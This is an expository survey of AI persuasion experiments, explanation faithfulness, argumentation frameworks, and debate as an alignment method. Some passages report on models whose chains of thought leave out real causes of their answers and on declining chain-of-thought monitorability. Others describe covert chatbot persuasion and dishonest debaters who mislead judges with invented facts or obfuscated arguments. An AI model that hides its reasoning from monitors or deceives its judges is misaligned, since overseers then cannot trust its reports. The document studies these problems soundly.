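The second row is especially relevant to alignment. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the system sent the one with the highest score, much as WebGPT had chosen among 64 answers. Choosing replies for persuasion made the conversations less accurate, even though the reward model was not trained to prefer falsehoods.

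The last row suggests that false claims were a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. Across all conditions, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's 2024 result, but Anthropic tested short written arguments, and the instruction Hackenburg and colleagues used raised the share of false claims only slightly.

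If falsehood isn't what persuades people, developers should be able to reduce false claims without making models much less persuasive when they are right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a similar idea by having models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories, though this protects people only if whoever deploys the model wants it to be accurate.

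### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used the same kind of before-and-after rating to compare AI systems with several groups of people. One group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many percentage points each group moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

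| Persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

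The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, and it only tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

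Participants were poor judges of whether those claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. These results complicate that distinction, because someone who receives 37 claims in about 14 minutes can't inspect many of them. A model could therefore mislead people without intending to, just by making claims faster than they can check them.

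The researchers also measured donations. Like Wang and colleagues, they chose Save the Children as the charity. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for it. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

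The ChangeMyView work had little influence on this research. The paper cites Tan and colleagues only to show that people report changing their political views online.

### Outside the survey

Other experiments have compared chatbots with political advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that, before the 2024 US election, Trump supporters who talked for about six minutes with a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved almost four points in her favour. Harris supporters who talked with a chatbot promoting Trump moved more than two points towards him.

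In all these studies, people had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

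Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On the attitude scale the researchers used, the gap was smaller but still about tenfold (0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36).

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a political argument. Their study is good evidence about one chatbot and one kind of policy, but it doesn't show that covert arguments are weak when people encounter them, since the chatbot could make its arguments only if the subject came up.

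*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not translated into the real world. The field experiment supports that view, but failing to notice an effect is weaker evidence than measuring a small one. A shift of one or two points could matter in a close election and still be hard to attribute to chatbots.

People who supervise AI systems are in a different position from voters. A voter can ignore a chatbot's political arguments, but the city official who asks an AI adviser about preschool has to read its case before deciding. The official's situation is closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of covert argument.

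Researchers who study such supervisors also need to measure accuracy as well as the size of the change. Suppose 50 of 100 officials answer each of two factual questions correctly. An AI adviser then argues for the right answer to the first question and the wrong answer to the second. Afterwards, 65 officials answer the first question correctly and 35 answer the second correctly. The adviser moved opinion by 15 percentage points each time, but the officials' average accuracy is still 50%.

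## Does a stated argument show why the system gave its answer?

When an AI adviser's argument persuades an official, the official may assume that the argument was also the adviser's reason. Suppose the adviser recommends the preschool subsidy and cites the lottery study. The study may have led to the recommendation. Or the adviser may have recommended the subsidy because the official's earlier messages favored it, and would have done so without the study. The official would read the same argument in both cases, so can't tell from the argument alone which one happened.

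If the recommendation rested on the study, learning that the lottery never took place should make the adviser reverse it. If it rested on the official's opinion, the adviser will keep recommending the subsidy and find another argument for it.

### Faithful to what?

Researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. In the first, a summary is faithful to its source if it adds nothing that the source does not support. If a council report states that preschool fees rose, and a summary adds that a staff shortage caused the rise, the summary is unfaithful even if there was a shortage. Someone can check this by comparing the two texts, as Kumar and colleagues had language models do.

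An explanation is faithful to a process if it reports what produced the answer. Comparing texts can't show whether it does, because the process is a computation inside the model. The adviser could summarise the lottery study perfectly and still have made its recommendation for another reason. The rest of this section uses "faithful" in this second sense.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They warn that researchers often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on reasons the program never used.

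Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't help either. They imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind each answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

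A better test is to change something and observe the result. For example, if an explanation names certain words as decisive, a researcher can delete them and see whether the answer changes. Such tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful much more easily than they can prove it faithful. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find a case that it gets wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of looking for perfect faithfulness.

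Training can easily widen the gap between the argument a system states and the reason it gave its answer. A system that learns to write explanations from human examples learns what people find plausible, and a reward model trained on raters' preferences also favors plausible explanations.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turpin and colleagues tested early models of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave the models multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave plausible reasons why (A) was correct but almost never mentioned the pattern, even though it was a real cause of their answers.

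Those models lacked the later training that rewards long reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested two models with this training in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

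Both studies show that written reasoning can omit a cause of the answer, but they leave open whether the rest of the reasoning affected it. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to complete a long calculation, and then the text has to contain some of the computation that leads to the answer.

Safety researchers still read chains of thought because a monitor can detect sabotage from an incomplete account of the model's reasoning, as long as that account reveals the sabotage. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how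 developers build models could weaken it.

By late 2026 there was evidence that the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning was weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can reason without writing anything down and control what their written reasoning shows. Several ordinary ways of improving models increase one of these abilities or the other, and the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

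Developers may be able to make a model's reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for instance because earlier training had compressed it. But reasoning can predict an answer without having caused it. If a model settled on the subsidy at once and then wrote three paragraphs in its favour, its reasoning would still predict its answer very well.

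### When the graph is the explanation

This problem rarely arose in formal argumentation. In Dung's framework, a fixed procedure takes a graph showing which arguments attack which others and determines which arguments are accepted. The graph and the procedure together fully explain the result, and anyone can repeat the calculation or delete an attack and see what changes.

The difficulty was extracting the right graph from a text. Li and colleagues note that analysts can spend hundreds or thousands of hours mapping the arguments in relatively short texts. In one large collection, annotators' agreement on which evidence belonged to which claim was only 0.57. If the graph is wrong, the explanation still shows faithfully how the procedure reached its verdict, but the verdict may have little to do with what the writer argued.

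Later frameworks added support links and numbers. In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. A rule then computes its final strength. One such rule, DF-QuAD, first combines all the supporters into a single number, and does the same for the attackers:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

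Two supporters of 0.5 each therefore count as 0.75. With no supporters, the combined support is 0. If b is the argument's base score, s its combined support and a its combined attack, then

final strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a

final strength = b − b(a − s) if a is greater

For example, the claim that preschool improves children's later results might start with a neutral base score of 0.5. The supporting argument, that children who attended do better at school, has a strength of 0.8. The attacking argument, that the families who use preschool are richer, has a strength of 0.4. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.4, so the claim scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If a score above 0.5 counts as true, the verdict is "true".

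Raising the attacker's score to 0.9 puts the attack ahead by 0.1. The claim then scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the verdict changes to "false", and the official can see that the attacker's score caused the change.

The same calculation applies to a second layer of arguments. Suppose the lottery study, with a strength of 0.6, attacks the point about richer families. That point falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.36) = 0.72. An official who learns that the lottery never took place can set the study's score to 0, and the claim drops back to 0.45.

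### Language models that fill in the graph

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, combined this rule with a language model. The work came from Francesca Toni's group at Imperial College London, and Toni was one of the researchers behind DF-QuAD. Their system judges whether a claim is true or false:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It can decline if it finds no convincing argument.
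2. In the two-layer version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
3. A separate instruction asks the model how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%, given its accuracy and how well it supports or refutes its target.
4. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

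The model never gives the final verdict. It writes each argument to support or attack a given point, so the intended links are known from the start. This avoids the old problem of recovering links from someone else's text, although an argument may still fail to support or attack the point as intended.

The claim also needs a base score, which Freedman and colleagues set either to a neutral 0.5 or to the model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. They tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and an eighth model only on the medical set. The table shows the share of correct verdicts with one layer of arguments for the two newest OpenAI models in the study.

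| Claims and model | Direct question | Model's own confidence | Chain of thought | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

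Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. That is fair for the version in the last column, which beat a direct question in eight of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, tied in four and lost in ten. But with a neutral start, where only the arguments determine the answer, the one-layer system lost to a direct question in 21 of the 22.

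Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) found the same weakness with a newer model in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. They used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates and discussions, such as whether a reply on ChangeMyView changed the poster's mind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly, but only 65.7% of the time with Freedman and colleagues' method and a neutral start. The method was not designed for questions like these, which were about who would win rather than what was true.

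Han and colleagues then adapted the method to debates. The model wrote arguments from the viewpoint of each actual speaker, and scored each argument's validity and the strength of its link separately. A second model, built to choose between fixed options, supplied the starting score. Accuracy rose to 78.4%, but the second model alone reached 77.0%, so the arguments added little. They helped most when that model's confidence was low. When it was 80% or more, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

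In one comparison, calculating the answer with the fixed rule worked better than letting a language model decide. The model had the same arguments, links and scores but was right only 75.1% of the time.

Other versions get their arguments from different sources. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models. ArgRAG builds its graph from passages that a search engine retrieves, and ArgEval builds reusable graphs from policy documents.

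When a system works from retrieved passages, letting the rule decide can make it much less accurate. On one fact-checking dataset whose sources often conflict, ArgRAG was right 68.7% of the time with ten passages, while a language model that simply read them was right 78.2% of the time. Han and colleagues did better with a compromise. Their program scores the passages for credibility, has the more credible of two conflicting passages attack the other, and computes which passages survive under Dung's rules. A language model then reads all the passages along with these results and decides.

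One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it described a tear caused by vomiting. The program rated the article's text above its headline, and the language model, which had previously answered "yes", correctly answered "no". Accuracy on the dataset rose to 80.3%. But this compromise gives up the guarantee that made the graph attractive, because the language model makes the final decision and nobody can be sure that it used the graph.

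### Where do the scores come from?

Even when the rule decides the answer, the explanation is faithful only from the scores onwards, because the scores themselves come from an opaque model. The official can see that the point about richer families scored 0.9, but not why. The model may have based the score on the evidence or on a confident tone, or it may have raised the score because it had already judged the claim to be false.

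Freedman and colleagues call their graphs inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned four years earlier that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers had made the same claim about attention, the part of a language model that weights some words more than others, but later studies cast doubt on whether those weights explained the model's answers.

A further problem with the version that uses the model's own estimate is that this starting estimate can largely determine the answer. One of Freedman and colleagues' examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. From a neutral start of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give only 0.575. To reach 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the model already leaned strongly towards "true"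 before the arguments were counted. A claim that starts at 0.9 stays "true" unless the attack outweighs the support by more than 0.44.

The accuracy figures support this. In five of the seven tests with OpenAI's models, the one-layer version that started from the model's estimate matched the accuracy of the model's confidence alone to two decimal places. The arguments may have changed some verdicts in both directions, but they made no net difference to accuracy in those tests. An official who read only the arguments would miss the main reason for many of the answers.

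Better scores would not necessarily remove the objection. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares direct prompting with three other ways of extracting a model's confidence in its arguments, across 36 configurations. It ranks the methods by the accuracy of the final verdicts. This is a sensible test of the scores' usefulness, but useful scores can still have the wrong causes, as the highlighted words do in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system.

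The essay *Alignment Gaps* suggests the more ambitious approach of translating the network itself into logical formulas and deriving explanations with formal guarantees. It says alignment researchers overlook this work. It also reports that current tools can verify properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, which are far smaller than leading language models. One reader replied that people who study deep networks need not discuss methods made for simpler systems.

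Toni's group has a more practical answer: users can contest each part. In one of their examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed that the argument was fallacious could correct the verdict by lowering the score to 0.5. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website for doing this. Users can change a score with a slider, add their own arguments or upload documents, and the site recomputes the verdict. It starts with at most two layers of arguments to avoid overwhelming users.

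Arguing with an ordinary chatbot offers no such assurance, since it may agree with an objection and then repeat its answer, or give way to a bad objection. Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's final strength. The change may have no effect, however. For example, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, the combined support stays at 1 whatever anyone adds. Another rule, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version in which the change always has some effect.

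This is an advantage over a chain of thought, but it depends on the user, because the slider works equally well for someone who is wrong. Freedman and colleagues left testing the system with people for future work.

Researchers could also test the scores without waiting for users to object. They could rewrite an argument in a less confident tone, or replace it with an irrelevant one of the same length, and ask the model to score the new version. If changing the tone changes the score and the irrelevant argument scores about as well as the original, the score does not measure the argument's strength.

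## Did debate as an alignment method build on argumentation research?

Freedman and colleagues had one language model argue both sides of a claim. The alignment method called debate instead has two AI systems compete, and a weaker judge decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose answers people can't check without help.

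### The game and its judge

In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a set limit. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, and the judge's verdicts are the training signal. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

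In one example, a judge asks two agents where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which appeals to the judge because it is warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The agents leave out other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues reason that if both agents always make their strongest reply, one line of argument is evidence of how the whole dispute would turn out. Similarly, a single game of Go between two professionals gives a novice some idea of who is better.

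The method depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true. Where lying is harder, an agent does best by telling the truth convincingly. Nobody assigns the agents sides, and they may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The judge also picks a clear winner, which IBM's team thought debate lacked, although the judge may pick the wrong one.

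### Why an opponent helps

Irving and colleagues supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources that solving them requires. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. What H can settle depends on who is allowed to speak:

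- If H answers the question q alone, it can solve the problems in the class P.
- If one unopposed agent can offer an argument x, H can settle the problems in NP. The answer is "yes" if some x makes H(q, x) accept. For example, a completed timetable proves that a timetable without clashes exists.
- If an opponent can reply with y, the answer is "yes" if some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every possible y. This takes H one step beyond NP.
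- If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. One of the paper's examples, counting prime numbers, shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a dishonest agent claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It then has to give counts for each half of the range that add up to 26. It says 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is right, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. The opponent picks the second half, and the agent has to split that too. After seven splits at most, the agent is claiming that a single number, such as 77, is prime. The judge divides 77 by 7 and awards the win to the opponent.

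The judge didn't have to count the primes, because the opponent showed which half to check after each split. Without an opponent, the judge would have to check both halves each time and would end up checking every number. Doubling the range adds only one split, so the method also works on ranges far too long to count.

The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that both agents have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to match this, and said the complexity results were only analogies.

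### A test with a few pixels

Their one experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The agents had no training and chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game. The table shows how often the judge was right.

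| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is not directly comparable with the first because the judge in those debates compared only two digits instead of ten, although the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and debate helped there too.

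Neither agent could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested whether a debater can mislead a judge by selecting true facts, but not whether it can get away with inventing them. WebGPT's developers had this kind of misleading selection in mind when they warned of cherry-picked references. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. In informal games they found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal experiments to others.

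Requiring the dishonest agent to name a digit and stick to it raised the honest agent's success rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. Argumentation researchers had been designing rules of this kind for decades.

### Dialogue games

A dialogue game is a set of rules for an argument. It specifies which moves each speaker can make and what each move commits them to. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviews these games and traces their modern study to the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970. Douglas Walton, who also developed the critical questions for appeals to experts, published two such games with Erik Krabbe in 1995. In their persuasion dialogues, two people disagree and each tries to win the other over. The usual moves are:

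| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Adds p | Ask why, claim the opposite, or concede p |
| Ask why p | None | Give a reason for p, or retract p |
| Give q as a reason for p | Adds q | Ask why q, or concede q |
| Concede p | Adds p | None |
| Retract p | Removes p | None |

Commitments are the statements that a speaker has publicly accepted. Some dialogue games forbid any move that would make a speaker's commitments inconsistent. Walton and Krabbe's game lets the other speaker point out an inconsistency and demand that the first speaker resolve it. Whoever makes a claim has the burden of proof and must support the claim when challenged or retract it. The person defending the original claim wins if the other concedes it, and loses by retracting it. Walton and Krabbe's game also ends after a fixed number of turns, even if no one has won.

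A speaker's commitments need not match their beliefs. In Prakken's example, a defendant can maintain their innocence throughout a trial while knowing they are guilty. Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool designed games in which a program can claim only what its stored beliefs support. An alignment researcher could not simply adopt that rule, because the rule works only if someone can look up what the system believes.

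*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) added a way to tell who is ahead at any point. Every move after the first either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. A move stands unless some attack on it stands, and the original claim's defender is ahead whenever that claim stands. In the stricter versions, speakers can attack only where it could affect who is ahead.

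### One exchange under two sets of rules

Suppose a dishonest AI adviser defends preschool with the lottery that never took place, and an honest critic questions it under Prakken's rules.

| Turn | Speaker | Move | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adviser | Preschool improves children's later results. | Adviser |
| 2 | Critic | Why? | Critic |
| 3 | Adviser | Because children who won places in a lottery read better than those who lost. | Adviser |
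| 4 | Critic | Why believe there was a lottery? | Critic |
| 5 | Adviser | Because the education department ran one. | Adviser |

At turn 5 the adviser could also have retracted its claim about the lottery or given another reason for its original claim. The rules did not allow it to question the critic's motives or deny having relied on a lottery. But they do not stop it from inventing the department's role. If the critic asks "why" again, the adviser can invent something else, and it is ahead after every answer, even a false one.

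As with critical questions, a dishonest critic could keep asking "why" forever. Prakken calls this filibustering and describes two remedies. The speakers can agree in advance on facts that nobody may dispute, or a third party can shift the burden of proof so that the critic must argue against the lottery.

Under the 2018 rules, the speakers can make any short statement. At turn 4 the critic would probably say outright that no lottery took place and that the department gave places to whoever applied first. The adviser could reply that it had meant a different study, or that the critic was quibbling because the rest of the case was so strong. Only the judge can punish such replies, by ruling against the adviser. But inventing a new fact doesn't automatically put the adviser ahead, because the judge may not believe it. The limit on statements also prevents filibustering.

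In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues would also give the judge a useful rule that refuting one of an opponent's arguments is enough to win. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered, so its opponent benefits from making many. Under the 2018 rule, an honest critic could beat an adviser that made 37 claims by showing that one was false. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find this unnatural and still believe the other 36.

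### Two decades of uncited work

None of the 33 references in the 2018 paper comes from argumentation research. Seven are about the psychology of belief and reasoning, mainly people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Another is a radio programme about competitive debating. Most of the rest are about machine learning, games and AI safety.

*Alignment Gaps* criticises the 2018 paper for not mentioning about two decades of research on argumentative dialogues, and recommends Prakken and Francesca Toni, among others. Its author, who worked at the technology company Ericsson, admits a bias towards argumentation.

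One reader hadn't heard of dialogue games and was glad to learn about them, but compared some of the essay's complaints to asking why a paper on human psychology did not cite one on mice. The author replied that nobody has to cite everything relevant, but that researchers should search for closely related work. If they find any, they can mention it, explain why it doesn't apply, or try it and show where it fails.

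Irving and colleagues could reasonably have argued that dialogue games did not apply. Most of these games have no judge, and many need a formal logic to check the arguments. They also define which moves are legal and leave strategy to the players, whereas the 2018 paper is about which strategy training will produce. Prakken wrote in 2006 that the study of the games' general properties was still at an early stage, so there were few theorems to borrow.

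One part of the older work is very close to the debate proposal. Prakken describes a game for Dung's grounded extension in which two players take turns defeating each other's last argument, and a player with no reply loses. An argument is in the extension if its defender can win whatever the opponent does. The complexity proof in the 2018 debate paper has the same structure, in which one side needs a good move against every possible move by the other. The 2018 paper added a human judge and the idea that agents could learn to play well through self-play, so that one game could take the place of checking every possible game.

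Irving and colleagues took the link between games and PSPACE from complexity theory, citing a standard textbook. They say they found debate while trying to better understand amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the system then trains on the person's combined answer. The Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* also covers the inspiration Irving took from AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program.

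### Arguments too tangled to refute

OpenAI researchers then tried the game with people as both debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the tricks dishonest debaters used and the rules the team added in response. Dialogue games in argumentation research already had counterparts to three of these rules.

| Trick | OpenAI's remedy | Counterpart in dialogue games |
|---|---|---|
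| Steering away from a weak point | Debaters object to specific claims, and one objection becomes the next topic | Each move must reply to an earlier one |
| Changing what an earlier statement meant | The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement | Commitments and cross-examination |
| Raising the same question repeatedly | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic | Bans on repetition |

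In Prakken's example of cross-examination, a witness says that a suspect was at home with them on a certain day. The prosecutor gets the witness to agree that they are both students and that the day was in the summer holiday, and only then asks whether all students are away at that time. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues trace their own idea of cross-examination to a conversation. Their version is stronger because the questions go to a saved copy of a debater, which can't tailor its answer because it doesn't know which part of the debate the answer will affect. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. These rules look like rediscoveries, with improvements that are possible only when the speakers are programs.

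None of them solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither knows where. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that it is not prime. To argue that it is prime, the dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and that takes far too much computation.

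A judge could probably see that this argument is suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano could build less obvious ones for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually it has either a true answer or a set of plausible falsehoods to defend a false one.

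Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. Checking 20 steps at random would find the error 2% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical to the judge, because the opponent could claim that either argument had an error somewhere, even though the claim would be false for the honest one.

Dialogue rules would not have helped much here, because the dishonest debater can answer every challenge, keep its commitments consistent and never change the subject. Shifting the burden of proof only changes which side is at a disadvantage. Tangled arguments win if critics must identify the faulty step, while honest arguments that are too long to check lose if the speaker must prove every step.

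Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been too optimistic. When debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust roughly those conclusions for which a debater could write out a complete proof that a fast checker could verify. Later theoretical work, such as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, tries to improve on this with debaters whose computing power is also limited, though greater than the judge's. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may not be enough, because a person may need the reasoning in a form too long for the AI system to write out, even if the system's own reasoning is short. The debate then has to break the problem into parts, which makes tangled arguments possible again.

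The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this. One agent breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second agent no longer has to know which one is false. The guarantee holds only if small changes in these probabilities do not change the final answer much, so it doesn't cover an argument that one slightly misjudged step could overturn.

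This theoretical work still draws mainly on complexity theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much checking a human judge has to do. Its seven references are all on debate as an alignment method or on complexity theory.

### Where the two fields have met

At about the time of the 2018 proposal, Sanjay Modgil, an argumentation researcher at King's College London, was applying his field to alignment. His *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* cites Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell on the danger that AI systems will pursue goals in ways that harm people. Russell and others had suggested that systems learn human values by observing and questioning people. Modgil objected that people often behave badly and are unsure what is right, especially about new technologies. He proposed that people and AI systems argue through such questions together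 in formal dialogues.

Modgil supports this with Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, so people are biased when they reason alone but reason better in groups. Modgil notes that the benefit depends on the participants sharing an interest in the truth. Debate as an alignment method can't assume that shared interest, because it is meant to work even if an agent would rather deceive the judge. Modgil also acknowledges that existing models of argument, like the complexity proof, assumed unlimited computing resources.

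Alignment researchers and argumentation researchers drew on the same psychologists' theory, but not on each other's work. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) found the theory, that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments, fairly convincing. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that it seemed obviously false.

Several researchers have since modeled the debate game mathematically. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses game theory. *Alignment Gaps* lists two versions that use argumentation, one inspired by dialogue protocols and the other applying Dung-style frameworks to moral debates. These two versions show that the older argumentation tools can describe debate, but they don't show that the tools would help a judge make better decisions.

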